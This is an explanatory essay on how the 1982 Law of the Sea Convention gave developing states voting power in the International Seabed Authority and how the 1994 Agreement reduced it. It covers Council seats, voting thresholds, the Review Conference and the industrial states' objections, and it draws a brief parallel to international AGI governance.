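# Developing-country voting power in the International Seabed Authority and how the 1994 Agreement reduced it

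## The deep seabed, the common heritage principle and the Authority

The International Seabed Authority (the Authority) is an intergovernmental organisation based in Kingston, Jamaica. Through it, the parties to the 1982 UN Convention on the Law of the Sea control mining in the Area, the seabed and its subsoil beyond any state's jurisdiction. Part XI of the Convention, which governs the Area, declared the minerals there the common heritage of mankind and gave developing states a large share of the votes over them. Few of those states had any prospect of mining the minerals themselves. In 1994 a second treaty, the 1994 Agreement, reduced their power in order to bring in the industrial states whose companies had the capacity to mine them.

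The history is a test of how much power votes give states that lack the technology they govern. A majority can refuse permission to mine, attach conditions and claim part of the proceeds, but it cannot force anyone to build a mining ship, and there may be no proceeds to divide if the states that could build one stay away. The same difficulty applies to proposals for an international project to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds people at most intellectual work, because most of the states that would be invited could not build it alone.

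### Polymetallic nodules

The dispute over the deep seabed began with polymetallic nodules, also called manganese nodules. These are dark, potato-shaped lumps of metal-rich rock that lie loose on the ocean floor, mostly several kilometres down. Buttigieg (2016), in *Arvid Pardo*, credits the British *Challenger* expedition with discovering them in 1873. Nodules occur in all the deep oceans, but Van Dyke and Yuen (1982), in *"Common Heritage" v. "Freedom Of The High Seas"*, placed the deposits worth mining mainly in one narrow band of the Pacific, from Baja California to about 1,000 miles south of Hawaii. Nickel was the main target, followed by copper, cobalt and manganese.

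Expectations of great wealth came largely from one book, *The Mineral Resources of the Sea* (1965), by the American mining engineer John L. Mero. Arvid Pardo, Malta's ambassador to the United Nations, read its figures into the record of the UN General Assembly's *First Committee, 1515th Meeting* (1967). They gave the number of years that the metal in the Pacific's nodules alone would last at the world's 1960 rate of consumption, and the same number for known reserves on land.

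| Metal | Tons in Pacific nodules | Years of supply, nodules | Years of supply, land |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manganese | 358 billion | 400,000 | 100 |
| Nickel | 14.7 billion | 150,000 | 100 |
| Copper | 7.9 billion | 6,000 | 40 |
| Cobalt | 5.2 billion | 200,000 | 40 |

Mero estimated that mining, shipping and processing would cost about $28.50 a ton, against metal worth $40 to $100. He also calculated that an operation large enough to supply all the nickel the United States consumed would produce three times the manganese and twice the cobalt the country used. Pardo concluded that unrestricted mining would hold down prices and shrink markets for countries that depended on exporting the same metals, which mattered to much of his audience. Developing states therefore had an interest in both sharing the new income from the seabed and protecting their existing export income.

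Pardo called commercial exploitation "imminent" in 1967, but Egede and Charles (2021) observe in *Common Heritage of Mankind and the Deep Seabed Area beyond National Jurisdiction* that he expected it too soon. By about 1980, five consortia, four multinational and one French, had spent some $200 million, by Van Dyke and Yuen's account, and had tested prototype equipment. None had machinery capable of sustained commercial recovery, and a full-scale project would cost about $1 billion. States spent the fifteen years after 1967 negotiating over income that nobody had earned, so they could promise it easily even though its value was hard to estimate.

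### Pardo's speech and the 1970 Declaration

In his speech on 1 November 1967, Pardo began with a gap in the law. The 1958 Convention on the Continental Shelf gave a coastal state rights over the adjacent seabed to a depth of 200 metres, and beyond that as far down as exploitation was possible, so the limit of those rights moved outwards as technology improved. Shigeru Oda, a Japanese jurist, read the definition to mean that all the submerged land in the world was already part of some state's continental shelf. Pardo predicted a scramble larger than the colonial one for Asia and Africa, missiles on the ocean floor, and a world in which the "strong would get stronger, the rich richer".

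He also warned poor coastal states that any hope of gaining from a division of the seabed was an "utter illusion". Advanced countries, he said, would not leave rich deposits alone merely because they lay under the theoretical jurisdiction of a state unable to exploit them. If he was right, legal title gives little protection to a holder without the means to use it, and the same may also be true of votes.

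Pardo's remedy was already in a memorandum that Malta had circulated in August. Galindo (2026), in *International Lawyers and the Uses of the Notion of Common Heritage*, reproduces its principles: no state could appropriate the deep seabed, exploration had to respect the UN Charter, use had to remain peaceful for ever, and the net financial benefits would go primarily to the development of poor countries. An international agency would act as trustee for all countries and supervise all activity there. Pardo, who is most often credited with the common heritage principle, did not want the General Assembly to do that job. Egede and Charles report that he believed technologically developed states would not accept oversight by a body in which small states had the same vote as large ones.

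Opinions differ on how much Pardo added. Odunton (2012), then the Authority's Secretary-General, judged that the speech had a greater effect on the rule of law in the oceans than any other statement. In Galindo's view, Pardo contributed eloquence and good timing more than new principles. President Lyndon Johnson had already said in 1966 that the ocean floor must remain "the legacy of all human beings", and several private bodies had drafted schemes for international control.

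In 1969 developing states carried a General Assembly resolution declaring seabed mining unlawful until an international regime existed. Van Dyke and Yuen give the vote as 62 to 28, with 28 abstentions. Almost all the developed states, including the socialist ones, voted against it, and the United States denied that it was binding.

A year later, on 17 December 1970, the UN General Assembly adopted the *Declaration of Principles Governing the Sea-Bed and the Ocean Floor* (Resolution 2749). The Assembly's voting record shows 108 states in favour, none against and 14 abstaining. This was close to consensus, whereas the earlier prohibition had passed by a majority and been disowned by the states capable of mining. The Declaration proclaimed the area and its resources the common heritage of mankind, ruled out appropriation by states or persons, and placed all exploitation under an international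 regime still to be established. It promised "equitable sharing by States in the benefits", with particular consideration for developing countries, and a treaty "generally agreed upon". States could agree to it because it left unsettled who would make decisions, by what majority, and who would do the mining.

### The New International Economic Order

The Group of 77, the coalition through which developing states negotiate at the United Nations, set out to give the common heritage principle specific content. In May 1974 its members secured a General Assembly declaration on a New International Economic Order, a programme for better commodity prices, control over natural resources and foreign companies, access to technology, and a larger say in international institutions. The seabed suited this programme unusually well because almost everything about it was still undecided, while claims and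 institutions on land were already established.

Pardo's trustee would have supervised the miners and distributed the revenue. The Group of 77 wanted an Authority that would decide who could mine and on what terms, mine on its own account, and answer to a body in which developing states held a majority. The Convention's preamble retains the link with the wider campaign, citing the 1970 Declaration and looking forward to "a just and equitable international economic order".

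The negotiators knew the weak point of the claim. In a 1977 United Nations conference paper, one participant conceded that the distribution of the technology was neither equitable nor entirely within the Authority's power, and that "pragmatism has prevailed over idealism". He thought the task now was to draw those who held the technology into "a special relationship with the rest of mankind".

### The principle in the Convention

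In the United Nations' *Part XI The Area* the negotiators turned the Declaration into treaty law. Four articles carry the core of it.

- Article 136 is a single sentence: the Area and its resources are the common heritage of mankind.
- Article 137 forbids any state, company or person to appropriate any part of the Area or its resources, and denies recognition to anyone who tries. All rights in the resources belong to "mankind as a whole", on whose behalf the Authority acts. Minerals can change hands once a miner has recovered them, but only under the Convention's rules.
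- Article 140 requires that activities in the Area benefit mankind as a whole, wherever a state happens to lie, with particular consideration for developing states and for peoples who have not yet gained independence. The Authority must provide for the equitable sharing of financial and other economic benefits.
- Article 141 opens the Area to all states, coastal or land-locked, without discrimination and for peaceful purposes only.

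Because mankind could act only through the Authority, the value of Article 137 depended on who controlled it. Article 140 requires that seabed activities benefit mankind, but only "as specifically provided for in this Part", so the strength of that duty depends on the detailed rules. Benefits are to be shared through "any appropriate mechanism", which the Authority would have to design. Malta's memorandum had earmarked the net proceeds primarily for poor countries, whereas the treaty requires only that their interests receive consideration. Part XI also covers only minerals, while Malta's later draft treaty, Buttigieg notes, would have put living resources beyond 200 miles under international management as well.

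Egede and Charles point out that the parties agreed in Article 311 never to amend the common heritage principle. The machinery for applying it had no such protection. The 1994 Agreement repeats the principle in its preamble, but it changed the machinery enough that the two writers consider the principle watered down.

### Mining as a freedom of the high seas

The United States and a minority of other industrial states held instead that anyone able to mine the deep seabed was already free to do so, just as anyone may sail or fish on the high seas. This tradition dates to the Dutch jurist Hugo Grotius, who argued in 1609 that the sea is open to common use. The 1958 Convention on the High Seas gave it a modern text. Article 2 lists four freedoms (navigation, fishing, laying cables and pipelines, and overflight) but introduces them with "inter alia", so the list is not exhaustive. In a commentary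 on the draft, the International Law Commission, the UN body of jurists that prepared it, had mentioned a freedom to explore or exploit the subsoil of the high seas.

Van Dyke and Yuen wrote to rebut this reading, and their arguments seriously weaken it. No government voted on the commentary. In a later version, the Commission said only that such exploitation "had not yet assumed sufficient practical importance" to need special rules. The treaty defines the high seas as parts of the sea, which suggests water. The commentary concerns subsoil, but nodules lie on top of the seabed. The origin of the phrase is also awkward for its American users, because it came from Georges Scelle, a French member of the Commission who had proposed an international authority for submerged areas beyond the territorial sea.

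All this undermines the claim that states had agreed on a freedom to mine, but it does not establish a prohibition. Van Dyke and Yuen acknowledge that the law may simply have been silent. The Group of 77 relied on the 1970 Declaration to argue that mining was prohibited. In *Developing Countries*, Lee (1979) paraphrases the Group's argument that the most representative organ of the international community had solemnly proclaimed the principle without dissent, and so no single nation could appropriate or exploit the resources. The central question was whether a General Assembly declaration can bind states in that way, and neither side could settle it by argument.

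Elliot Richardson, the chief American negotiator until 1980, recognized how much the dispute depended on each side's starting assumption. If mining is a freedom, every rule and every payment is a concession by the miner. Senator Russell Long took that view when he objected to paying millions for rights that Americans "presently enjoy at no cost". If the nodules belong to the world, nobody has access until an agreement grants it, and only the terms are open to argument. Richardson counted a dozen or 15 countries on the American side. Van Dyke and Yuen put at least 130 on the other, 119 of them in the Group of 77. A UN trade body voted 107 to 9 in 1979 that unilateral action would be legally invalid, but the nine opponents included the United States, Japan, West Germany, France and the United Kingdom, which together had much of the world's capacity to mine the seabed.

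The developing-country majority still had a say over something miners wanted, which was an exclusive and undisputed right to a site. A company about to spend $1 billion needs that right, and a freedom to mine that is open to everyone does not provide it. The United States could restrain its own citizens and make agreements with like-minded governments, but it could not bind other states. Van Dyke and Yuen concluded that American companies could not profitably mine outside a recognised seabed authority. If they were right, the majority's votes were worth roughly what a miner would pay for undisputed title, which is a lot when metal prices are high and very little when nobody is ready to mine.

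### The Authority's organs and the parallel system

Part XI and the 1994 Agreement together give the Authority the following organs.

- The Assembly is the organ in which every member has one vote.
- The Council, whose 36 members the Assembly elects, is the executive organ and decides on applications to explore or mine.
- The Secretariat, under a Secretary-General, runs the administration.
- The Legal and Technical Commission is a body of experts that examines mining applications and advises the Council.
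- The Economic Planning Commission has the task of studying how seabed mining affects countries that produce the same metals on land, though the Legal and Technical Commission was still doing its work when Egede and Charles wrote in 2021.
- The Finance Committee, an addition of 1994, advises on the budget and other money matters.
- The Enterprise is the Authority's own mining company, planned in 1982 to mine on behalf of all members.

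The Group of 77 wanted the Authority to control all mining directly, while the industrial states wanted it only to issue licences. The compromise, called the parallel system, allows mining both by the Enterprise, the Authority's own mining body, and by contractors, which are state bodies or private companies that hold a contract with the Authority. Each contractor needs a sponsoring state, a member that backs its application and is responsible for supervising it. The application, called a plan of work, becomes a contract once approved.

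Under the 1980 draft, as Van Dyke and Yuen describe it, a developed state or private company had to submit two mine sites to the Authority. The Authority granted it one and kept the other, the reserved area, for the Enterprise or for developing countries. The Enterprise and developing countries could therefore benefit from prospecting that they lacked the technology to do themselves, but mining a reserved area still required money and equipment.

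### From 1967 to 1994

- 1967: Malta circulates its memorandum in August and Pardo speaks on 1 November. The General Assembly sets up a committee of 35 states to study the question.
- 1968: The Assembly makes the committee permanent, with 42 members. By 1973 it has 91, as Elisabeth Mann Borgese records in her introduction to Pardo (1975), *The Common Heritage*.
- 1969: Developing states carry the resolution against mining before a regime exists.
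- 1970: The Assembly adopts Resolution 2749 and decides to call a conference on the law of the sea.
- 1973: The Third UN Conference on the Law of the Sea opens in December. Pardo, after a change of government in Malta, is no longer in its delegation.
- 1974: The Assembly declares a New International Economic Order.
- 1980: The US Congress passes a law for licensing American seabed miners.
- 1981: The new Reagan administration suspends American participation in the talks to review the draft treaty.
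- 1982: The conference adopts the Convention. The United States, West Germany and the United Kingdom reject it, mainly, in the view of the International Seabed Authority (2022), because negotiators had never resolved their ideological differences over Part XI.
- 1994: The General Assembly adopts the 1994 Agreement on 28 July, and the Convention enters into force on 16 November.

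## Voting power under the 1982 Convention

Control of the seabed's minerals depended on the Authority's voting rules. Developing states could expect to win votes in the Assembly by numbers alone. In the Council, which took most of the decisions that mattered to a mining company, they could expect about two-thirds of the seats. That was enough to pass some decisions but not others, and on several of the largest questions a single member could block them.

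### The Assembly as supreme organ

Article 157 bases the Authority on the "sovereign equality of all its members", so a member's vote in the Assembly does not depend on what it pays or mines. Procedural questions need a simple majority of members present and voting. Substantive questions need two-thirds, which must include a majority of the members taking part in the session. Yost (1983), in *The International Sea-Bed Authority Decision-Making Process*, counted 150 states at the conference and more than 120 in the Group of 77. If all 150 had joined the Convention, the Group would have held about four-fifths of the Assembly's votes, and the Group's share would have risen with each industrial state that stayed out.

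Under Article 160, the Assembly is the supreme organ because it is the only one to which every member belongs. The 1982 text empowered it to set the Authority's general policies, elect the Council, assess each member's contribution to the budget, decide how to share out revenue and suspend a member's rights. The Assembly also decided which organ should deal with any matter the treaty had not assigned.

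The Assembly's supremacy was limited in law. The other organs were accountable to it only "as specifically provided for" in the Convention, and Article 158 barred each organ from impeding the powers of another. The Assembly could use many of its powers only on a proposal from the Council. It elected the Secretary-General from the Council's candidates and voted on the budget that the Council submitted. If it disliked the Council's rules on revenue sharing, it had to return them for reconsideration. It had even less control over mining regulations, which took effect provisionally as soon as the Council adopted them and stayed in force until the Assembly approved them or the Council changed them. A quarter of the members could also delay a vote by asking the Seabed Disputes Chamber, the Convention's court for seabed cases, whether a proposal was lawful.

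Yost concluded that the Assembly could not interfere when the Council authorised a company to mine. The United States was less sure. According to the record of the United Nations' *168th Plenary meeting* (1982), its delegate, Ratiner, introduced an amendment meant to stop the Assembly from developing powers that nobody had envisaged. He also wanted a rejected budget to go back to the Council, so that the Assembly could not rewrite it. The text that the conference adopted contains no rule for handling a rejected budget.

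### The 36 seats on the Council

Article 161(1), reproduced in the United Nations' *Part XI. Section 4*, divides the Council's seats into five categories, which the Assembly fills in the order listed.

| Category | Seats | Who qualifies | Places fixed in advance |
|---|---|---|---|
| (a) Consumers | 4 | States with more than 2 per cent of world consumption or net imports of the metals | The largest consumer; one Eastern European socialist state |
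| (b) Investors | 4 | The eight states with the largest investments in seabed mining | One Eastern European socialist state |
| (c) Exporters | 4 | Major net exporters of the same metals from land | Two developing states whose economies depend on those exports |
| (d) Special interests | 6 | Developing states that are populous, land-locked, major importers, potential producers or among the least developed | All six |
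| (e) Geography | 18 | Any member, so as to balance the regions across the whole Council | One for each of five regions |

The Assembly's majority could not use these elections to pick compliant consumers or investors, because under Article 161(2) each group nominates its own representatives. Wolfrum (1995), in *The Decision-Making Process According to Sec. 3 of the Annex*, reads this to mean that the Assembly can only confirm the names it receives, although this was still disputed when officials drafted the Assembly's rules of procedure.

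Eight seats were certain to go to developing states, two as exporters and six for special interests. Three were certain to go to the Soviet bloc, through categories (a), (b) and (e). The United States protested that it had to compete with its own allies for seats while the Soviet Union and its partners did not. Yost describes the seat for the largest consumer as the final concession to that complaint. Oxman (1981), in *The Third United Nations Conference on the Law of the Sea*, reported that the six remaining consumer and investor seats were generally expected to go to the United States, Japan and four Western European countries.

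The 18 geographical seats decided the overall balance. They had to be allocated so that the distribution was equitable across the whole Council, so a region that won more seats in the first four categories received fewer geographical ones. Sweden and some other Western countries with little mining of their own thought this put them at a disadvantage, and wanted a better chance of election because they would be paying heavily for the Enterprise. According to Oxman, the United States sympathised but opposed any increase in Western seats. It assumed that the other groups would demand proportional increases, and that a larger Council would weaken the protection that the Council's voting rules gave to mining states.

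Wolfrum expected developing states to hold 22 to 25 of the Council's 36 seats, Western states eight to ten, and Eastern European states three or four. He was writing about the Council after the 1994 Agreement, but his figures also apply to 1982 because the categories had changed so little. Yost, drawing on Oxman's work, estimated 24 developing, nine industrialised and three Soviet-bloc members.

### Four levels of decision

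Article 161(8) sorts the Council's decisions into four levels. The vote counts below assume that all 36 members are present and vote.

| Level | Votes to pass | Votes to block | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple majority | 19 | 18 | Questions of procedure |
| Two-thirds | 24 | 13 | Directives to the Enterprise; agreements with other international organisations; recommending compensation for developing states that lose mineral exports; requests for advisory opinions |
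| Three-fourths | 27 | 10 | The Authority's specific policies; the proposed budget; candidates for Secretary-General and for the Enterprise's board; control over mining operations; closing areas to protect the environment |
| Consensus | No formal objection | 1 | Mining regulations; rules on revenue sharing; measures to protect land-based producers; amendments to Part XI |

Absences and abstentions lowered the number of votes needed, because the fractions applied only to members present and voting. If six members abstained and the remaining 30 voted, a two-thirds majority required 20 votes, so 11 opponents could block it. A three-fourths majority required 23, so eight could block it. But a decision of substance also needed a majority of the whole Council, so it could never pass with fewer than 19 votes.

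When members disagreed over which voting threshold applied, the Council used the higher one unless it decided otherwise by that same threshold, which favoured the minority. Some powers were also subject to a second threshold. For example, three-fourths of the Council could issue an emergency order suspending operations that threatened serious harm to the marine environment, but the order lapsed after 30 days unless the Council confirmed it by consensus. A contractor's sponsoring state, if it sat on the Council, could therefore end the suspension after 30 days by objecting.

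### What the developing states could pass and block

The range in Wolfrum's estimate matters, because the two-thirds line runs through the middle of it.

| Seats held by developing states | Extra votes needed for two-thirds | Extra votes needed for three-fourths | Seats held by all others | Could the others block two-thirds? | Could the others block three-fourths? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 22 | 2 | 5 | 14 | Yes | Yes |
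| 23 | 1 | 4 | 13 | Yes, if united | Yes |
| 24 | 0 | 3 | 12 | No | Yes |
| 25 | 0 | 2 | 11 | No | Yes |

If the developing states held 24 seats and all voted together, they could direct the Enterprise and recommend a compensation scheme on their own. With 23 seats, they needed one more vote. To adopt a budget proposal, nominate a Secretary-General or set specific policies, they always needed votes from two to five other members, most likely from the Soviet bloc. Yost thought the bloc's interests were hard to predict, because its members both produced and consumed the metals, were developing seabed technology, and might also want to please the developing countries.

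Developing states' power to block proposals was much more secure than their power to pass them. Even with 22 seats, they had nine more votes than they needed to defeat a proposal requiring a two-thirds majority, and 12 more than they needed to defeat one requiring three-fourths. Western states with nine seats were four votes short of blocking a two-thirds proposal and one short of blocking a three-fourths one. To pass their own proposals, they needed 15 to 18 votes from other states. Each side could therefore stop most of what the other wanted, but developing states needed far fewer additional votes to pass proposals.

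This analysis assumes that developing states would vote as a bloc, but there were good reasons to doubt it. Wolfrum warned that traditional blocs were an unreliable guide to voting, because a state's stake in seabed mining was likely to matter more than its region. Cuba, India and South Korea had registered as pioneer investors, a status for early investors in seabed mining. Yost noted that the richer members of the Group of 77 were, or would become, consumers of minerals that other members exported. The Group had also struggled to agree on matters that did not divide North from South, such as the rights of land-locked states. The figures in the table are best read as the most that a united Group could achieve.

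### Decisions that required consensus

Article 161(8) defines consensus as "the absence of any formal objection". When someone made a proposal on one of these subjects, the Council's President had 14 days to find out whether any member would object. If so, the President had three days to set up a conciliation committee of up to nine Council members, which had another 14 days to find a version everyone could accept. If the committee failed, it reported the grounds of the objection and, as Wolfrum explains, the proposal fell. The Council could not put it to a majority vote instead.

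Under the 1982 rules, the Council could adopt the detailed mining code and the formula for dividing revenue only by consensus, so a single member could block either one. Once the Legal and Technical Commission had recommended a mining application, the Council could reject it only by consensus among all its members other than those backing the applicant. American officials who feared that a hostile majority would control access to the minerals overstated its power, as did delegations that described the Council as a democratic body ruled by its majority.

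Developing states agreed to consensus although they had refused a narrower veto. Oxman records an attempt to break the deadlock by letting any regional group block a decision if its members were unanimous. Developing countries rejected it because they opposed in principle anything resembling the UN Security Council veto. Consensus was easier to accept because it gave every member of the Authority's Council the same power to object, whether a small African copper exporter or the United States. But only Council members had this power, and while the largest consumer always had a seat, most developing states had to compete for one or wait their turn.

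The effect of a universal veto also depended on which rules were already in place. Under the Convention, a Preparatory Commission of signatory states would draft the first mining regulations, which would apply provisionally until the Authority adopted its own. If those drafts suited the mining states, any one of them on the Council could later block a change, so Yost urged the United States to sign and take part in the drafting. If no drafts emerged, an objector could hold up mining itself. Ratiner warned in April 1982 that Article 137 could amount to a moratorium until rules existed. A stalemate over revenue sharing left the Authority with no agreed way to distribute money, a much greater loss to the states expecting to receive it than to those whose companies would pay it.

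### The Review Conference

The developing states' strongest voting power lay outside the Council. Article 155 of the 1982 Convention required the Assembly to call a Review Conference 15 years after 1 January of the year in which commercial production began. The conference would assess whether the system had benefited mankind as a whole, whether the reserved areas were being mined as effectively as the others, whether anyone had gained a monopoly, and whether states had shared the benefits equitably.

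It would then have worked in stages.

1. For five years the conference would seek agreement on any changes by consensus.
2. If it had still not agreed on the system of exploration and exploitation, it had twelve months in which three-fourths of the Convention's parties could adopt amendments.
3. The amendments then went to all parties for ratification.
4. Twelve months after three-fourths of the parties had ratified, the amendments entered into force for every party, including those that had voted against them or never ratified.

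If the conference did not reach agreement, a new system could have bound states that opposed it no earlier than about 21 years after mining began. The conference also had to keep the common heritage principle, the Authority and the ban on claims of sovereignty, and its amendments could not affect rights under existing contracts. Within those limits, it could have replaced the parallel system, for example by making the Enterprise the only miner, as the Group of 77 had originally wanted.

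At the Review Conference, the Group might not have needed any other votes. With 150 parties, a three-fourths majority would be 113, and the Group had more than 120 members. Amending Part XI by the ordinary route was much harder, because an amendment needed consensus in the Council and then the Assembly's approval. Under either route, an amendment became binding on all parties once three-fourths of them had ratified it, but no Council member could veto what the Review Conference sent out for ratification.

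In the April 1982 debate the draft still set the threshold at two-thirds. Ratiner said he could not understand the logic of spending years seeking every state's consent and then letting two-thirds of them change the bargain without the others' agreement. The United States and its co-sponsors proposed that no amendment take effect until every party had ratified it. Norway's Jens Evensen, speaking for a group of 11 developed countries that was trying to mediate, acknowledged that Article 155 was part of the compromise by which the conference had adopted the parallel system, but he considered it a serious obstacle to universal acceptance and proposed deleting the binding effect. The final text raised the threshold to three-fourths and kept the binding effect.

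Under Article 317, an outvoted state could leave the Convention on one year's notice, as could any other party. An amendment also took one year to enter into force after the last necessary ratification. Oxman wrote in 1981 that everyone assumed the United States would leave if a new mining system that it had not ratified came into force. The majority could therefore change the law for the mining states only while those states chose to remain parties. Nobody tested this, because the 1994 Agreement abolished the Review Conference before commercial mining had begun.

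### The claim to a proportionate voice

James Malone, President Reagan's special representative for the law of the sea, complained that the Authority did not give a proportionate voice to the nations its decisions would affect most. According to Yost, he meant the United States, as the probable largest consumer of seabed metals, the largest contributor to the Authority and the home of several companies that wanted to mine. Malone objected that American access to the minerals would depend on the votes of competitors and of states that did not want mining to start.

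Ten votes could block any three-fourths decision, and Western states were likely to have nearly that many. Ratiner argued in April 1982 that the industrial countries could not always count on ten votes, because they had competing interests on many questions and were unlikely to vote as a bloc. He proposed that special-interest and regional groups each have the power to block certain decisions, and pointed out that land-based producers could use this power as easily as industrial countries. His argument has some force, but it also weakens the fear of a united Group of 77, because developing states had competing interests too.

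Developing states replied that every state should have an equal vote. Commenting on the 1980 draft, Ecuador's delegation said it could accept neither weighted voting nor a disguised veto for particular states, and that the Council should decide by democratic majority, according to a United Nations record. Article 157 included the principle of sovereign equality, although the Council's reserved seats for consumers, investors and exporters had already qualified it. At the closing session in 1982, according to another United Nations record, a speaker described the Authority's decision-making structure as a compromise between the third world's voting majority and those with financial and technological power.

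Yost also disputed who was most affected. Copper made up 93 per cent of Zambia's exports in 1978, and cobalt and copper together made up 82 per cent of Zaire's in 1979. A fall in metal prices that was merely convenient for American industry could have ruined either country, so votes in proportion to the stakes would not obviously have favoured the United States. She also rejected the analogy with the Security Council. Its founders gave five powers a veto because they thought those powers best able to keep the peace, which benefited everyone, whereas a veto for mining states would serve mainly their own economic interests. Her case is persuasive on fairness but weaker as a prediction of what the United States would accept, because she relies on the consensus rule and says little about the budget and the policies that 27 votes could settle.

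Bräuninger and König (2000), in *Making Rules for Governing Global Commons*, approached the same dispute as a problem of expected outcomes. They took the positions of 149 states on six seabed policies and estimated what each state could expect under different voting rules. Their model considers every coalition that might form and treats coalitions of like-minded states as more probable. For a given rule, it multiplies the probability of each coalition by the value to the state of the policy that coalition would produce, and adds up the results:

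Expected value of a rule = Σ (probability of coalition × value of its policy to the state)

A state should prefer a new rule only if this total is higher than what it already has. Bräuninger and König found that the calculation accounted for both the supporters and the opponents of the 1982 rules. It leaves out the value that developing states placed on equality for its own sake, as they acknowledge by assuming that states judge rules by their results. But it does include the comparison that a mining state had to make between a seat on the Council and the freedom to mine that it believed it already had, which the seat had to improve on.

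## The industrial states' refusal and the renegotiation of 1990 to 1994

In 1982 the United States gave up a seat in the Authority to keep its freedom to mine. Several of the Convention provisions it rejected had begun as American offers. Most industrial states either refused to sign the Convention or signed but did not ratify it. In 1994 the states that had ratified it agreed to rewrite Part XI on terms close to those the United States had asked for.

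### Kissinger's offers of 1976

By 1976 the conference had stalled over whether the Authority should control all mining or only issue licences. Henry Kissinger, the US Secretary of State, tried to break the deadlock with two sets of proposals. In April he backed the parallel system, with its reserved areas. He also accepted a share of revenue for the international community and a temporary limit on seabed production tied to growth in the nickel market.

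A reserved site was of little use to an Authority with no money or equipment, so in early September he offered more. The United States would help finance the Enterprise so that it could begin mining at about the same time as the private companies. It would also agree to provisions on transferring technology and to a review of the whole system after about 25 years.

Developing states treated these offers as a condition for letting private companies into the Area. Over the next five years negotiators turned them into treaty obligations that were heavier than the original offers. Help with technology became a duty on private firms to sell it, and the periodic review became a conference that could bind states without their consent. American officials therefore had some grounds for complaining in 1982 that the text went beyond what their government had proposed. But the developing states had already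 made their own concession by accepting private access to the nodules, and nobody proposed withdrawing that access.

### The American statute of 1980

President Carter signed the Deep Seabed Hard Mineral Resources Act in June 1980, while his delegation was still negotiating a treaty on seabed mining. The Act treats seabed mining as a freedom of the high seas and disclaims any American sovereignty over the ocean floor. American companies need a licence from the National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration to explore and a separate permit to mine. Congress barred commercial mining before 1988 to leave time for a treaty. It also set up a fund, financed by a small tax on recovered minerals, that the United States could later use to meet its treaty obligations.

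Under the Act, the United States could also recognise the licences of "reciprocating states", meaning governments with compatible laws. Supporters presented the scheme as a temporary measure for companies that needed some legal protection to keep spending. It was also a bargaining tool, because it gave the mining states an alternative if the talks failed. At the UN General Assembly's *101st Meeting* (1994), Iran's delegate was still asking governments to review such laws, describing them as obstacles to a universal treaty. The 1994 Agreement did not require any state to repeal them.

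### Reagan's objections

The Reagan administration suspended its part in the talks and then spent most of 1981 reviewing the draft. On 29 January 1982 the president announced six objectives. *The 1994 Agreement and the Convention* (Oxman, 1994) lists them alongside the specific complaints officials made that year.

| Reagan's objective | What his officials objected to in Part XI |
|---|---|
| Do not deter seabed mining | A ceiling on production, which they called protectionist, and the Authority's discretion in sharing out the permitted tonnage |
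| Assure access for qualified miners | No guarantee that a qualified American applicant would get a contract; privileges for the Enterprise; no mining of other minerals until the Authority wrote rules for them |
| Give members a fair role in decisions | Policy made by an Assembly with one vote per state; no guaranteed American seat on the Council; too little American influence there |
| No amendment without each member's approval | A Review Conference that could change the system for states that had not ratified the change |
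| Set no bad precedents for other organisations | Production limits and compulsory transfer of technology, on principle as well as for their cost |
| Be acceptable to the Senate | Compulsory transfer of private technology; participation by national liberation movements, and money for them |

Apart from reserving a Council seat for the largest consumer, the conference resolved almost nothing on the list. The administration maintained that it was "not seeking to change the basic structure of the treaty" and promised to support ratification if the negotiators met all six objectives. James Malone told Congress he expected the Senate to approve a treaty that met them.

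The list reflected more than one administration's ideology. At the UN General Assembly's *100th Meeting* (1994), Britain's delegate recalled that in 1984 his government had told Parliament it objected to the cost of the system, an expensive and bureaucratic Enterprise, discrimination against private firms, the voting rules, technology transfer, production limits and the payments due from contractors. Sweden, one of the countries that called themselves the Friends of the Convention, told the General Assembly that it had always thought the system too cumbersome, and too costly relative to what mining was likely to earn.

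### The vote of 30 April 1982 and the pioneer investors

The conference had worked by consensus for nine years until the United States asked for a recorded vote. On 30 April 1982 the delegates adopted the Convention by 130 votes to 4, with 17 abstentions. The United States voted against it, as did Israel, Turkey and Venezuela, whose reasons were mainly unrelated to mining. The Soviet Union, most of its allies and several Western European states abstained.

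Most of the states that could mine were not among the 130 that voted in favour. Companies from nine Western-aligned industrial countries had invested in nodules. Of these countries, Canada, France and Japan voted in favour. Belgium, Italy, the Netherlands, the United Kingdom and West Germany abstained, and the United States voted against.

On the same day, the conference adopted Resolution II, which created the status of pioneer investor, partly to try to keep those companies inside the system. A state body or consortium qualified by spending at least $30 million on seabed mining, at least a tenth of it on locating and studying a particular site. Registering that site with the Preparatory Commission cost $250,000 and gave the investor the exclusive right to explore there and high priority when mining began. But a state had to sign the Convention before it could put an investor forward. India,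 France, Japan and the Soviet Union registered sites in 1987, and China and an Eastern European consortium that included Cuba did so later.

The consortia with American members stayed out and relied on national licences. West Germany, the United Kingdom, France, Japan and the Soviet Union had all passed seabed mining laws by the end of 1982. In September 1982 the United States, the United Kingdom, France and West Germany agreed on how to settle overlapping claims. In August 1984 those four joined Belgium, Italy, Japan and the Netherlands in an understanding that none would license a site that another had already licensed. The United States issued four exploration licences that year. The Preparatory Commission declared in 1985 that claims made outside the Convention were wholly illegal, but such claims continued.

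These arrangements protected a company against its most likely competitors, but not against anyone else. No one tested them, because metal prices stayed low and no company was ready to mine.

### What sixty ratifications could and could not do

The Convention needed 60 ratifications, from any states, to enter into force. The Group of 77 had twice that many members. Guyana deposited the sixtieth ratification on 16 November 1993, so the treaty would bind its parties a year later. The European Commission's *Communication from the Commission to the Council* (1994) reported 61 ratifications by July 1994, all from developing countries except those of Iceland, Malta and the former Yugoslavia.

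That was enough to create the Authority but not to pay for it. The parties were to lend the Enterprise half the cost of its first mine, interest-free. If a full-scale project cost about $1 billion, as estimates around 1980 suggested, the loans would have come to some $500 million. Because the largest expected lenders had not joined, the remaining members would have had to find more money or settle for a smaller Enterprise. They would also have had to maintain the Authority with all its organs and staff for at least 15 years before any mining was likely to start.

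The Convention also lacked miners: of the states behind registered pioneer investors, only Cuba had ratified it by July 1994. India, a leading member of the Group of 77 with a site in the Indian Ocean, had not. The duty to transfer technology fell on companies that held contracts with the Authority, so it was worthless unless companies with technology applied for contracts.

According to the European Commission, the developing states accepted the need for changes only because of political and economic developments at the time and the costs they would have faced without the industrialised states. Although the Commission was writing for governments on the other side of the negotiations and left out the developing states' interest in the rest of the Convention, its point about costs is hard to dispute.

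### The Secretary-General's consultations

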